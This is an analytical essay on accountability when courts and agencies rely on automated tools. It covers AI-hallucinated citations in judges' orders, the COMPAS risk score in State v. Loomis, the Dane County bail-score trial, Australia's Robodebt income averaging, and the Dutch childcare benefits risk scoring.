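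At the appeals court argument, Rob McDuff, who represented the plaintiffs, agreed that the matter was serious but replied that "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). He has a point, since Wingate had heard both sides in June and may well have made up his mind before the clerk opened Perplexity. If so, the order supports the legal realists' complaint that judges decide first and find their reasons afterward. Wingate maintained that the false material had no bearing on his reasoning, but nobody outside his chambers can test that claim because his letter includes neither the clerk's instructions to Perplexity nor the text it produced.

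On 22 October 2026 the panel vacated (cancelled) the injunction and sent the case back for a different judge to hear. *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a post on the conservative blog Hot Air, reproduces long passages from Judge Jerry Smith's opinion, including his description of the proceedings as "a botch job" and his suggestion that Wingate, or "its AI agent", had manipulated the law "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda". Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the last paragraph, which vacated the injunction and reassigned the case, and not the remarks about Wingate's motives.

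Smith found the legal analysis itself wrong, so the state might well have won its appeal even if nobody had used AI. The hallucinations mattered more in the decision to change the judge. The panel asked whether Wingate would have substantial difficulty putting his earlier views aside, whether the public would think less of the courts if he stayed on the case, and whether the benefit of a new judge outweighed the drawbacks. In the extracts that the National Law Review (2026) printed, the panel based its answer to the first question on the replacement order, from which Wingate had cut the false facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. The panel also thought that a judge in his position would feel an "understandable" temptation to prove that his first view had been right.

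This is the ordinary argument for separation of roles, and it applies to any judge who has to reconsider an embarrassing mistake. It also suggests that the panel would have had a much weaker case for removing Wingate if he had stated in July 2025 which findings were false and why the remaining evidence was enough.

### Who caught the errors, how fast and at what cost

The parties' lawyers found the errors by far the quickest, in two days and with one short motion, because they knew who their clients were and which declarations they had filed. It also helped that the errors were crude. If the tool had slightly misstated what a real witness said, the lawyers would have had to compare the order with the evidence line by line. The losing side also had a reason to look and could pay someone to do it, while a prisoner suing without a lawyer would be in a much worse position.

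The reporters found the false citation to Cousins five days after the replacement order. Anyone with access to a legal database could have confirmed the error in minutes, but the reporters had no power to make the court act. According to Smith's opinion, the false citation was "discovered" at the oral argument, thirteen months after the newspaper had reported it. In the meantime, Wingate had based an injunction on the order. Bovens's distinction between supplying information and being held to account fits this case well, since the error was public but no body with authority over the order acted on it.

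The Fifth Circuit ruled fourteen months after the injunction, when the restraining order had already expired. Until then, the state could not enforce the disputed parts of the law. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs then had several weeks to ask for a rehearing, and that the law would come into force seven days after that deadline or after a refusal. The plaintiffs lost their injunction and must now persuade a new judge, although neither they nor their lawyers wrote the false passages. The panel described the wasted work as "already on the balance sheet" and treated it as unavoidable.

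The lawyers got Wingate to correct the text, but only the Fifth Circuit could remove the injunction's legal force and reassign the case to another judge, which it did on appeal. Until it ruled, every complaint about the order went to Wingate himself, so he was reviewing his own conduct when he decided whether to explain the errors and whether the public could see the original.

The first order survived on record largely because the state, which lost, had saved a copy. The clerk's office also had one, but someone would have needed to know it existed to ask for it. Without the state's copy, the appeal judges could have read the tidy replacement dated 20 July and known little about the earlier order, unless they noticed the entry about the change and followed it up.

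Grassley's letter led to an explanation of what had gone wrong, which the parties' requests to Wingate had not. Such letters are an awkward way to get an explanation, because senators choose which judges to question, and a senator who dislikes a ruling could use a letter to pressure the court during the case. A duty to explain substantial corrections to the parties would have produced the same information sooner and without involving a politician.

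The consequences for the people involved were modest. Wingate lost one case, and he wrote that he had taken "appropriate action" regarding the clerk but gave no details. Vance and Bose point out that judges increasingly punish lawyers for AI errors, while there is little accountability when a judge's own chambers make them.

### Other judges who signed false citations

Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey also withdrew an opinion that contained hallucinations, in a case involving CorMedix. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research without permission and without telling anyone. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* quotes Neals's letter to Conrad, in which he stressed that chambers policy prohibited generative AI for research and drafting and that the intern's law school had its own ban. As in Mississippi, the decision went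 out before the usual review.

Neals's ban made no difference because nobody detected the breach in time. A ban may even make errors harder to find, because an intern who breaks it has good reason not to tell the judge which paragraphs came from ChatGPT and need a closer look.

Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an Oklahoma judge admitted to a state investigator that he had himself used ChatGPT to research a ruling and had cited two fictitious cases in it. Supervising junior staff would not have caught the error, though a clerk with permission to check the judge's work might have.

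In the cases behind the 2026 Georgia rulings, the false citations came from outside the court. American trial judges often let the winning side's lawyers draft the order for them to sign, and the Georgia trial courts signed orders with false citations from a party's draft. The California judge whom an appeal court reprimanded in March 2026 had made much the same mistake. This can happen even to a judge who keeps AI out of chambers altogether. It is also a more basic failure to separate roles, because a lawyer for one side has written what the public will take for the court's own reasons.

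False text has reached judges' orders through an intern, a clerk, a judge and a party's lawyer. Rules about who may use which program cover only some of these routes. A rule that the judge may not sign an order until someone has looked up every citation would cover all four, but only for citations.

### What court rules ask of judges

The US federal courts' interim guidance on AI, which Conrad described to Grassley, warns judges and staff against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. It also recommends extreme caution when using AI on novel legal questions. Judges and staff should review and independently verify everything an AI program produces, and they remain accountable for all work done with its help.

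The warning about novel questions is reasonable, but it would not have directed anyone to the worst errors in the Mississippi order. According to Wingate, Perplexity was used to pull together information from the docket. This is close to the kind of work Chief Justice Menon of Singapore thought AI suited best, yet the resulting draft got the parties' names wrong. The instruction to verify everything does cover those errors. But repeating it in national guidance does not solve the problem, because Wingate's chambers already had a practice of reviewing every draft and nobody applied it to this one.

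Conrad also told Grassley that his office knew of incidents "anecdotally" and did not systematically track them nationally. Without a count, the federal courts cannot tell whether hallucinations in judges' orders are becoming rarer under the guidance. The Volokh Conspiracy advises litigants to check any adverse decision for hallucinations, because checking costs less than an appeal. This is good advice, but it leaves the losing party to check the court's work for errors, and many cannot afford to.

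The Victorian Law Reform Commission's proposed principles focus more on the person who has to challenge a decision. The Commission notes that people may not know a program was involved, which makes a challenge harder. The parties in Mississippi did not know for three months, until Wingate wrote his letter. They could still challenge the order because its errors were obvious. Disclosure would matter much more if the errors were subtler. A lawyer who knows that a language model summarised the filings knows to check the summary against them, as the parties in Evans could after Judge McNall's disclosure.

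The Quebec guidelines bar judges from using generative AI to formulate reasons, which would have ruled out much of what Wingate's clerk apparently did. Neals's experience suggests that such a ban still needs to be backed by checks.

Most of these rules require checking, but it is not clear how much. A July 2026 study of New York's court rules finds that they require it without evidence of error rates. This is a practical problem for whoever does the checking. Suppose an order cites forty cases and four are false. A clerk who looks up ten at random has about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one false case, which would be enough to send the whole draft back. If only one is false, the chance falls to 25 per cent, and the clerk has to look up all forty to be sure of finding it. A more accurate program may therefore need more thorough checking, at a time when the people doing it have become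 used to finding nothing wrong.

A court could also use error rates to judge whether the program saves time. If a clerk needs two hours to verify a draft that would have taken three hours to write, the saving is small, and it brings a risk that the older method did not have. Courts could collect the figures with fairly little effort by having staff log each false citation or misstated fact they find before an order goes out. In Wingate's chambers, where staff now print out every cited case, they could start by logging the cases they cannot print.

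## Risk scores in criminal courts

A risk score estimates how likely people with a similar history are to commit another crime, and a judge may read it when deciding on bail or prison. Disputing a score is harder than disputing the Mississippi order, which the lawyers could prove wrong by showing that a plaintiff or a case did not exist. American courts have used risk scores for years, so there is a leading judgment about them and, unusually for this subject, a randomised trial.

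### What the sentencing judge saw

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 judgment in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* arose from a drive-by shooting. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges, but the plea agreement still allowed the judge to take them into account.

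Before sentencing Loomis, the judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe, uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three bars, each on a scale of one to ten. They show the risk of reoffending before trial, the risk of reoffending in general and the risk of reoffending violently. Loomis scored as high-risk on all three. The bars place a defendant in a group of similar people and do not give that individual's chance of reoffending.

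Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections staff place offenders and plan their treatment. The background report warned against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The prosecutor nevertheless told the court that the scores were factors in choosing the sentence. Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history and the risk tools suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis's two sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision.

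Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Northpointe treats the method behind COMPAS as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors. David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, testified that the court did not know whether the program had compared him with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis also objected that COMPAS took gender into account, but because the method was secret, the two sides could not agree whether it treated being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men.

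### What the court allowed

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It agreed that defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that Loomis had no way to examine how his scores were calculated. But he could see the scores, and the report listed 21 questions about his record with their answers, such as that he had 12 earlier arrests. The court thought it was enough that he could check those answers and argue that other facts made the scores misleading.

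Judges in Wisconsin may use a COMPAS score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison an offender or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender is supervised in the community. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

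It is hard to see how a judge could follow all of these rules at once. If a low score can keep an offender out of prison, an offender with a high score loses that chance. Loomis went to prison because the court refused him probation.

The court also ordered that every background report containing a COMPAS score include written warnings to the judge that Northpointe keeps its method secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether the program rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. The warnings also include the facts that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population and that Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

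Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss a score's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a "significant problem", since the lawyers for both sides could answer few questions about how it worked. Northpointe, which could have explained the program, had asked to file a brief, but the court refused without giving a reason.

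### Whether a judge's discretion cures a score's defects

The court assumed that a judge who knows a score's limits will give it the right weight. Wisconsin's corrections department predicted that its staff would disagree with a computed score in about 10 per cent of cases, and the court expected judges to exercise discretion in the same way.

To correct for an error in a risk score, a judge must know roughly how large the error is and whether the score is too high or too low. A judge who is warned that nobody has validated COMPAS in Wisconsin still does not know whether a score of eight should be a six or a ten.

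The warning about minority offenders is even harder to act on. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) recounts the news organisation ProPublica's finding that COMPAS had nearly twice the false positive rate for Black defendants as for white ones. A false positive is a person rated high-risk who does not reoffend. Yet COMPAS met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score corresponds to the same likelihood of reoffending in every group.

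Some made-up figures show how both findings can be true. Suppose that 60 per cent of people with a high rating and 20 per cent of those with a low rating reoffend, whatever their race. If 50 out of 100 Black defendants get a high rating, 60 of the 100 will not reoffend, and 20 of those 60 will have had a high rating, a false positive rate of 33 per cent. If 20 out of 100 white defendants get a high rating, 72 will not reoffend, and 8 of those 72 will have had a high rating, a rate of 11 per cent. Leaving the scores alone keeps this disparity in place, but a judge who lowered Black defendants' scores to compensate would be sentencing people by race, which the constitution forbids.

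Discretion does not help much, either, if the judge mistakes the score for new evidence. Horne later said that COMPAS had reinforced the view he had formed from Loomis's record. But according to Northpointe's guide, the scores depend largely on criminal history. Loomis's arrests probably counted against him once when the judge read the file and again when he looked at the COMPAS bar chart. The official in the taxi-licence example made the same mistake with the summary and the score.

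Horne also said that he would have imposed the same sentence if he had never seen a COMPAS score. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight". Horne may well have been right, because Loomis had a long record, and Loomis's lawyer said he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had not mentioned COMPAS. However, Horne had named the risk tools among his reasons at sentencing, and he was now judging his own earlier reasoning. In Wisconsin, a defendant has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor. Few defendants will manage that if the judge can answer that the factor made no difference.

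An appeal court cannot repeat the sentencing hearing without the risk score to see whether the sentence would change, but researchers can test the score's effect across many cases by showing it to judges in some and hiding it in others.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, took part in such a trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. It concerned bail instead of sentencing and used a different score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Scientists funded by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, developed the PSA from past data, according to Harvard's Access to Justice Lab, which ran the trial. The score uses nine factors, mostly from a person's criminal history. It takes account of age but not race or gender. Unlike Northpointe, the PSA's developers have published how it works.

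Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the design in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Court staff calculated the score for every case. If the case number was even, they gave the judge a printout with a six-point score for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, a yes-or-no flag for violent crime and an overall recommendation. If the number was odd, the judge did not see the printout. Prosecutors could not steer cases into either group, because only the clerk who assigned the numbers knew them in advance.

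In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added information about the defendant's job, family or record. The judge then chose between a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) and cash bail (money the defendant has to pay to go free). The judge did not have to follow the recommendation. These decision-makers were court commissioners, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, although the researchers call them judges.

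The analysis covers 1,891 people from the first year of the trial, each followed for 12 months. The judge gave a signature bond to 705 of the 943 people whose scores stayed hidden and to 705 of the 948 whose scores were on the printout. In the first group, 28 per cent committed a new crime, compared with 27 per cent in the second. Imai and colleagues found some signs that the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men rated as risky, but it had little effect on racial differences.

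Going by these totals, the score seems to have hardly mattered. A later paper by much the same group, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), compared the judge's decision with the recommendation in each case, including the cases where the judge had not seen the recommendation.

| Judge's decision compared with the PSA recommendation | Score hidden | Score shown |
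|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Judge more lenient | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge stricter | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw the score, with a standard error of 2.0, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The judge set cash bail about as often with the score as without it, but more often for people for whom the PSA recommended it and less often for the others.

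When the judge departed from the score's recommendation, the judge was usually more lenient. When shown the score, the judge rejected 162 of 335 recommendations for cash bail, nearly half, but only 70 of 613 recommendations for a signature bond. Overall, the judge disagreed with about a quarter of the recommendations, well above the 10 per cent that Wisconsin's corrections department predicted for its staff. Automation bias was evidently not overwhelming in this court.

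It is harder to tell whether the departures were good, because nobody can observe how a person with cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. The random split helps because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would offend on a signature bond. If people who offend after getting a signature bond make up a smaller share of one group, the judge must have set cash bail for more of the people in that group who would have offended.

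Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the score did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. They also did not find that the judge was especially good at choosing which recommendations to override. But following the PSA every time would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because more people who would have stayed out of trouble would have been given cash bail.

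This only partly supports the *Loomis* court's premise. The judge's discretion protected people from some of the score's excess severity, but a judge who never saw the score did about as well. The New York simulations that Winter cites were much more favourable to the machine. They tested a different program and relied on differences between strict and lenient judges instead of a randomised trial.

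Some of the disagreement may have been about values. Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA's recommendations may be too severe unless a new crime is considered much worse than unnecessary bail. A judge who rejects a recommendation may accept the prediction but disagree with how the county weighs these two harms. Because the method is public, outsiders can propose a different one. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), by researchers from the trial, uses its data to look for better scoring and recommendation rules.

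The trial was limited to one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their results as an illustration based on interim data. The group revised the data between the two papers, and the recorded share of people who missed a court date fell from 29 to 18 per cent. A judge who sees the score in half the cases may also start to reason the same way in the other half, which would make the score's effect look smaller than it is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate trials with several judges and examine how much such design choices can change the measured effect.

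A hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin suggests that the score has most influence in close cases. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail, and the defence wanted a signature bond. The official, Asmus, called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, which favoured the signature bond. In a case this close, a judge could hardly claim that the result would have been the same without the score.

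The county stopped randomizing before it had the final results. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that staff would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The Community Justice Council heard the findings four years later. Once every judge saw every score, the county no longer had the comparison group it needed to tell whether the score's effect was changing.

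Newer research may show more about why judges depart from scores. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a sister trial in four Utah counties, where judges make the first bail decision online from written files, without a hearing. The researchers obtained the papers the judges saw, so they can compare each departure with that evidence. In Dane County, a judge might have departed from the score because of something a defence lawyer said in court.

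Courts could collect some of this information themselves. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) recommends that the county clarify its override procedures and monitor how judges use them. If the court recorded each score, the judge's decision and a one-sentence explanation of any override, it could check whether its judges override scores for similar reasons, and defendants could cite earlier overrides in their own cases.

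### Why an explanation may not be enough

The debate about fairness does not help a defendant who thinks his own score is wrong. Narayanan argues that it has drawn attention away from such people, and that a lack of procedural protections, such as explanations and appeals, is one of the main reasons automated decisions keep causing harm. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, Loomis would still have been unable to properly challenge his score.

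Stewart describes four ways a challenge can fail besides opacity, where a person never learns the reasons for a decision. A person may have an explanation but no evidence to check it against. They may have the evidence but no forum that will hear them, or a forum whose reviewers follow no clear standards. Or they may win the challenge, but nobody corrects the decision.

Loomis's main problem was that he had an explanation of his risk scores but not enough evidence to challenge them. He knew that the scores reflected his criminal history, but he could not check the calculation, compare himself with similar defendants or test how different answers would have affected the result. Stewart finds that people who successfully challenge automated decisions do so in one of these three ways.

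Suppose another defendant's COMPAS report rates his general risk at eight out of ten and lists 12 earlier arrests. He remembers only nine. His lawyer obtains the police records, finds that four of the entries refer to a single arrest, and has the number corrected to nine. So far, the safeguard that the *Loomis* court relied on has worked.

However, the judge still has the score of eight, and nobody in the courtroom knows what the corrected score would be. An explanation that criminal history contributed most to the score would be just as true with nine arrests as with 12. The prosecutor says that nine is still a lot. The judge says the sentence would be the same either way, and the lawyer cannot show otherwise.

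If the lawyer could run the program again with the correct number, the score might fall from eight to five, and she could argue that a clerical error caused her client's high rating. If it stayed at eight, she could drop the point. She could do the calculation on paper if the formula were published, as the PSA's is. She would still need data about other defendants to know whether arrests predict reoffending equally well in her client's neighbourhood, where the police may stop people more often.

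Stewart proposes a right to run such tests. Within 30 days of a decision, the affected person could request access, submit up to 50 altered versions of their details and see how the score changes. The organisation would have to use the version of the program that produced the original score. It would not have to reveal the formula, which would greatly weaken a trade-secret objection like Northpointe's. In a criminal case, the right would have to begin when the defendant receives the background report, because 30 days after sentencing he may already be in prison.

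The right would also cover scores that only advise a human. If a small correction changes the score greatly and the judge says the score made no difference, Stewart thinks it is fair to ask why the court uses the score at all, a question Horne never had to answer.

Stewart's statistics are less persuasive than his example. His 168 cases date from 2012 to 2025. Among those that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence won 101 of 109, while people without access won one of 11. Four of those who lost had received a detailed explanation. Stewart acknowledges that lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove and that strong cases may be more likely to gain access. The figures therefore do not show that access causes success.

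One researcher coded all the cases, and there are inconsistencies. The totals differ between tables, and Murphy v. Macy's is listed as a case with access in the text but without access in the appendix. Loomis is counted as having had no access, although he had his scores and 21 of the answers, which seems to meet Stewart's definition of partial access. Stewart also attributes the phrase "a significant problem" to the Wisconsin court, but only Abrahamson used it. Correcting the totals would not, however, change the position of the defendant with nine arrests.

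### The comparison with unaided judges

If the court excludes the risk score, the judge still has to guess whether the defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court warned against conclusions about human nature that merely seem right at the time, and said that courts and corrections officers had often relied on intuition or standard practice to decide treatment and supervision. Two judges might reach different conclusions from the same file. A defendant also cannot find out exactly how a judge would have decided if the file had shown nine arrests instead of 12. Stewart agrees that scores allow exact tests of this kind, which are rarely possible with human decisions.

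This is a good argument for scores if someone is allowed to test them. Loomis could not rerun COMPAS, just as he could not rerun Judge Horne's decision. But he was better placed to challenge the judge, because Wisconsin law requires judges to explain their reasoning at sentencing, and a higher court can set aside a sentence if they do not.

The Dane County results suggest that judges' intuition has some value, since the unaided judge did better than the formula alone. Researchers could establish this only because they had a score for every case to compare with the judge's decision. A court could therefore calculate scores without showing them to judges before they decide, and use them afterwards to look for unusual patterns, such as a judge who sets cash bail much more often than colleagues do for people with the same score.

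If the judge does see the score, the court could at least choose a published formula, give the defence the inputs before the hearing and recalculate the score after any correction. Narayanan points to a more basic dispute over whether the state should lock people up for crimes they might commit, as judges did long before they had scores.

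## Automated welfare debts in Australia and the Netherlands

Welfare debt schemes in Australia and the Netherlands lasted for years even though both countries had independent courts, and appeals failed to stop them for nearly opposite reasons. Unlike Eric Loomis, who could not prove that his risk score was wrong, hundreds of Australian welfare recipients persuaded a tribunal to doubt the way a program had calculated their debts. The agency kept using the same calculation for everyone else. In the Netherlands, parents whom the tax authority ordered to repay childcare benefits could also appeal, but the highest administrative court agreed with the authority about the rule that ruined many of them.

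### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australians who receive benefits while doing part-time or casual work often have to report their income every fortnight, because it can reduce that fortnight's payment. The tax office separately records what an employer paid someone over a longer period, often a whole year. The scheme that became known as Robodebt began as a pilot in 2015 and compared the two records to find overpayments going back to the 2010–11 tax year. Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the Department of Human Services used a method called income averaging, which spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights it covered and treated the result as the person's true income.

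Suppose a casual worker is employed by the same company all year but gets shifts only in the first half. She earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, a total of 26,000 dollars, and claims no benefits. In the second half she has no work, claims unemployment benefit and truthfully reports an income of zero. The program divides 26,000 dollars by 26 and assigns her an income of 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

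Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 100 dollars. An income of 1,000 dollars would cut the benefit by 450 dollars, so over 13 fortnights she appears to have received 5,850 dollars too much. The department also assumed that overpayments were the recipient's fault and added a 10 per cent recovery fee, which brings her debt to 6,435 dollars. The program has also set her income too low for the months when she worked, but this doesn't reduce her debt, because she received no benefit then.

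Robodebt used a fixed rule that was not learned from data, so it was much easier to criticise than the secret COMPAS formula. Averaging income gives the right answer for someone with a steady salary, but a badly wrong one for many people who claim benefits. The expert who studied averaging for the later public inquiry wrote in The Conversation that it works particularly poorly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

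According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand in 2014, before the scheme began, and found that just over 95 per cent of them differed.

Before Robodebt, staff seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that her income was regular. They also used tax office data to look for discrepancies, but a compliance officer then reviewed the most suspicious files and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Under Robodebt, the department dropped that review. It sent the recipient an income figure and asked her to disprove it, which could mean finding payslips from a job she had left six years earlier. If she did not reply, or the department found her explanation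 unsatisfactory, it assumed that she owed the money.

### The legal advice that ministers did not see

In Australia, the Department of Human Services ran welfare payments, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. This separation of roles worked at first. In 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that debts based on averaged income might not be consistent with the legislation, which requires the department to assess income fortnight by fortnight. In January 2015, Social Services told Human Services that the plan would need a change in the law.

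Human Services responded by changing the description of the plan. Officials removed the references to averaging and new legislation from a draft brief for the minister. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". Ministers who had not followed the drafting were therefore likely to misunderstand what they were approving. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the proposal was being prepared.

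One department can check another's plan only if the other describes it honestly. Social Services had the expertise to see that averaging was unlawful, and had said so, but it could not easily object once averaging no longer appeared in the text. If the original legal advice had been attached to the cabinet papers, ministers could at least have asked what had changed since the lawyers wrote it.

### Rulings that helped one person at a time

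Anyone who received a debt notice could appeal free of charge to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. A tribunal member looked at the evidence afresh and could replace the department's decision. At the first tier, hearings were private, the department did not attend, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. Either side could then take the case to a second tier, where both had to take part and the tribunal usually published its decision.

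Kyrou, who was president of the tribunal when he gave his account, reports that first-tier members made 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the use of averaging, and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances. Nearly four in five of these decisions questioned the department's method. An Australian Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the scheme raised illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, so there was only about one decision on averaging for every 800 people affected.

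The most important ruling came in March 2017, when Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, had to decide whether averaged tax data could prove a debt. He used his power to make the department answer specific legal questions, and invited it to the hearing. The department sent written submissions that left two questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful, and it sent nobody to the hearing. Carney held that averaged data was not enough evidence of an overpayment and could not create a debt in law. He told the department to recalculate the debt from the person's fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain.

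A government lawyer found no legal error in the decision and advised that there were no grounds for an appeal. The Department of Human Services nevertheless complied with such rulings only in individual cases, if at all, and continued to average other people's income. It justified this by pointing out that not every tribunal member had rejected the method. It also did not tell members hearing later cases about the adverse rulings, although Australian agencies have a duty to help the tribunal and to act fairly in litigation.

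An appeal to the second tier would have settled the disagreement between members. It would also have made the cases public, as The Canberra Times pointed out. In May 2018 a departmental official recommended against appealing another adverse ruling because an appeal would bring averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. Some officials said they had wanted to spare the recipients further litigation. The inquiry was sceptical of this explanation, which in any case could not justify ignoring whether a government program was legal.

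The rulings did not reach the people who could have acted on them. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a key 2017 tribunal decision that robodebts were not legally enforceable. Nobody told the head of the department about the adverse rulings, although the law required her to take relevant tribunal decisions into account.

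Someone whose debt the tribunal cancelled had no reason to take the case to a higher body. The department was a party to every case, so it could accept each defeat and keep using the method. Even if it lost every appeal, it could have gained money overall, as long as most people paid without appealing.

### The Ombudsman, two lawsuits and the end of averaging

The Commonwealth Ombudsman was another safeguard in Australia, because he can investigate a whole program without waiting for someone to appeal. He began investigating Robodebt in early 2017 after heavy public criticism. In April he concluded that it was operating consistently with the legislation, which gave the department an official finding to cite when people questioned the scheme's legality.

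The Ombudsman had based this conclusion on misleading information. Social Services had told his office that its original legal objection concerned an earlier, different version of the plan. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. An outside investigator who relies on the agency for documents is in much the same position as a judge who reads only a summary.

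In early 2019 the Ombudsman drafted a follow-up report with a part on the scheme's legality. The head of Human Services, Renée Leon, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain" and asked him to remove that part, and he did. On 27 March she received draft advice from government lawyers suggesting that averaging would probably lose in court. Two days later the Ombudsman sent her an advance copy of the shortened report, and she did not correct what she had told him.

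By then a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, had asked the Federal Court for judicial review. Five days after she filed, the department recalculated her debt. A second recipient, Deanna Amato, sued in June. In both cases the government tried to avoid a ruling on averaging. The tribunal's rulings against the department had stayed out of public view because the department did not appeal them. A public lawsuit with lawyers on both sides was harder to keep quiet, and it forced the department to ask for proper advice on whether it could win.

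On 24 September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found that the use of averaging did not comply with the law. Leon took five weeks to give the opinion to her minister and six to give it to Social Services. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, and lawyers began a class action the same day. The Federal Court declared Amato's debt invalid later that month, with the government's agreement. The scheme closed in June 2020.

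Judicial review, despite its narrower scope, contributed more to ending Robodebt than several hundred full tribunal appeals. The court sat in public, its ruling would have bound the department in every similar case, and the department could not decline to take part. The tribunal members were better placed to judge the facts, and most of them were right about the law, but their decisions were binding only in the individual case.

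### What the scheme cost

*Accountability and justice* puts the illegitimate debts at about 1.73 billion Australian dollars. The government pursued about 381,000 people for almost 752 million dollars, often through private debt collectors. It later cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and promised to repay the money it had collected. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement that added 112 million dollars. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million to settle an appeal that relied on evidence from the public inquiry.

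Robodebt failed even as a way of saving money. The government budgeted for savings of 4.77 billion dollars over eight years. The Attorney-General's Department puts the actual savings at about 406 million and the cost of running and dismantling the scheme at about 971 million, a net loss of about 565 million. The scheme also harmed recipients. Two mothers told the inquiry about sons who had died by suicide after being caught up in it, and the inquiry was confident that there had been other such deaths.

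The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which a new government set up in August 2022, could question ministers and officials in public and provided the forum that Bovens's definition of accountability requires. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found serious corrupt conduct by two of them, Withnell and Wilson, but not by the other four, including the former minister Scott Morrison. The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because important admissions they had made in its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.

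Blame was not especially difficult to assign in this case. People had chosen the rule, received legal advice about it and hidden that advice, and much of this was documented. The department had measured the errors in advance, so there was no responsibility gap. Even so, the findings against two officials came eleven years after the proposal.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and later checks what they were entitled to. From 2013 it used a learned risk score to decide which applications to check. Developers had trained the model on past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that one factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The applications with the highest scores went to an official for review.

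The official saw that an application had a high score but not why. Cofone uses this situation to argue that an agency must be able to defend its own inferences. The missing explanation also made the review much less useful. An official who knows that a missing invoice raised the score can ask for the invoice and close the file. Without that explanation, the official has to look for anything that might be wrong, and a year's worth of contracts, invoices and bank statements often contains something.

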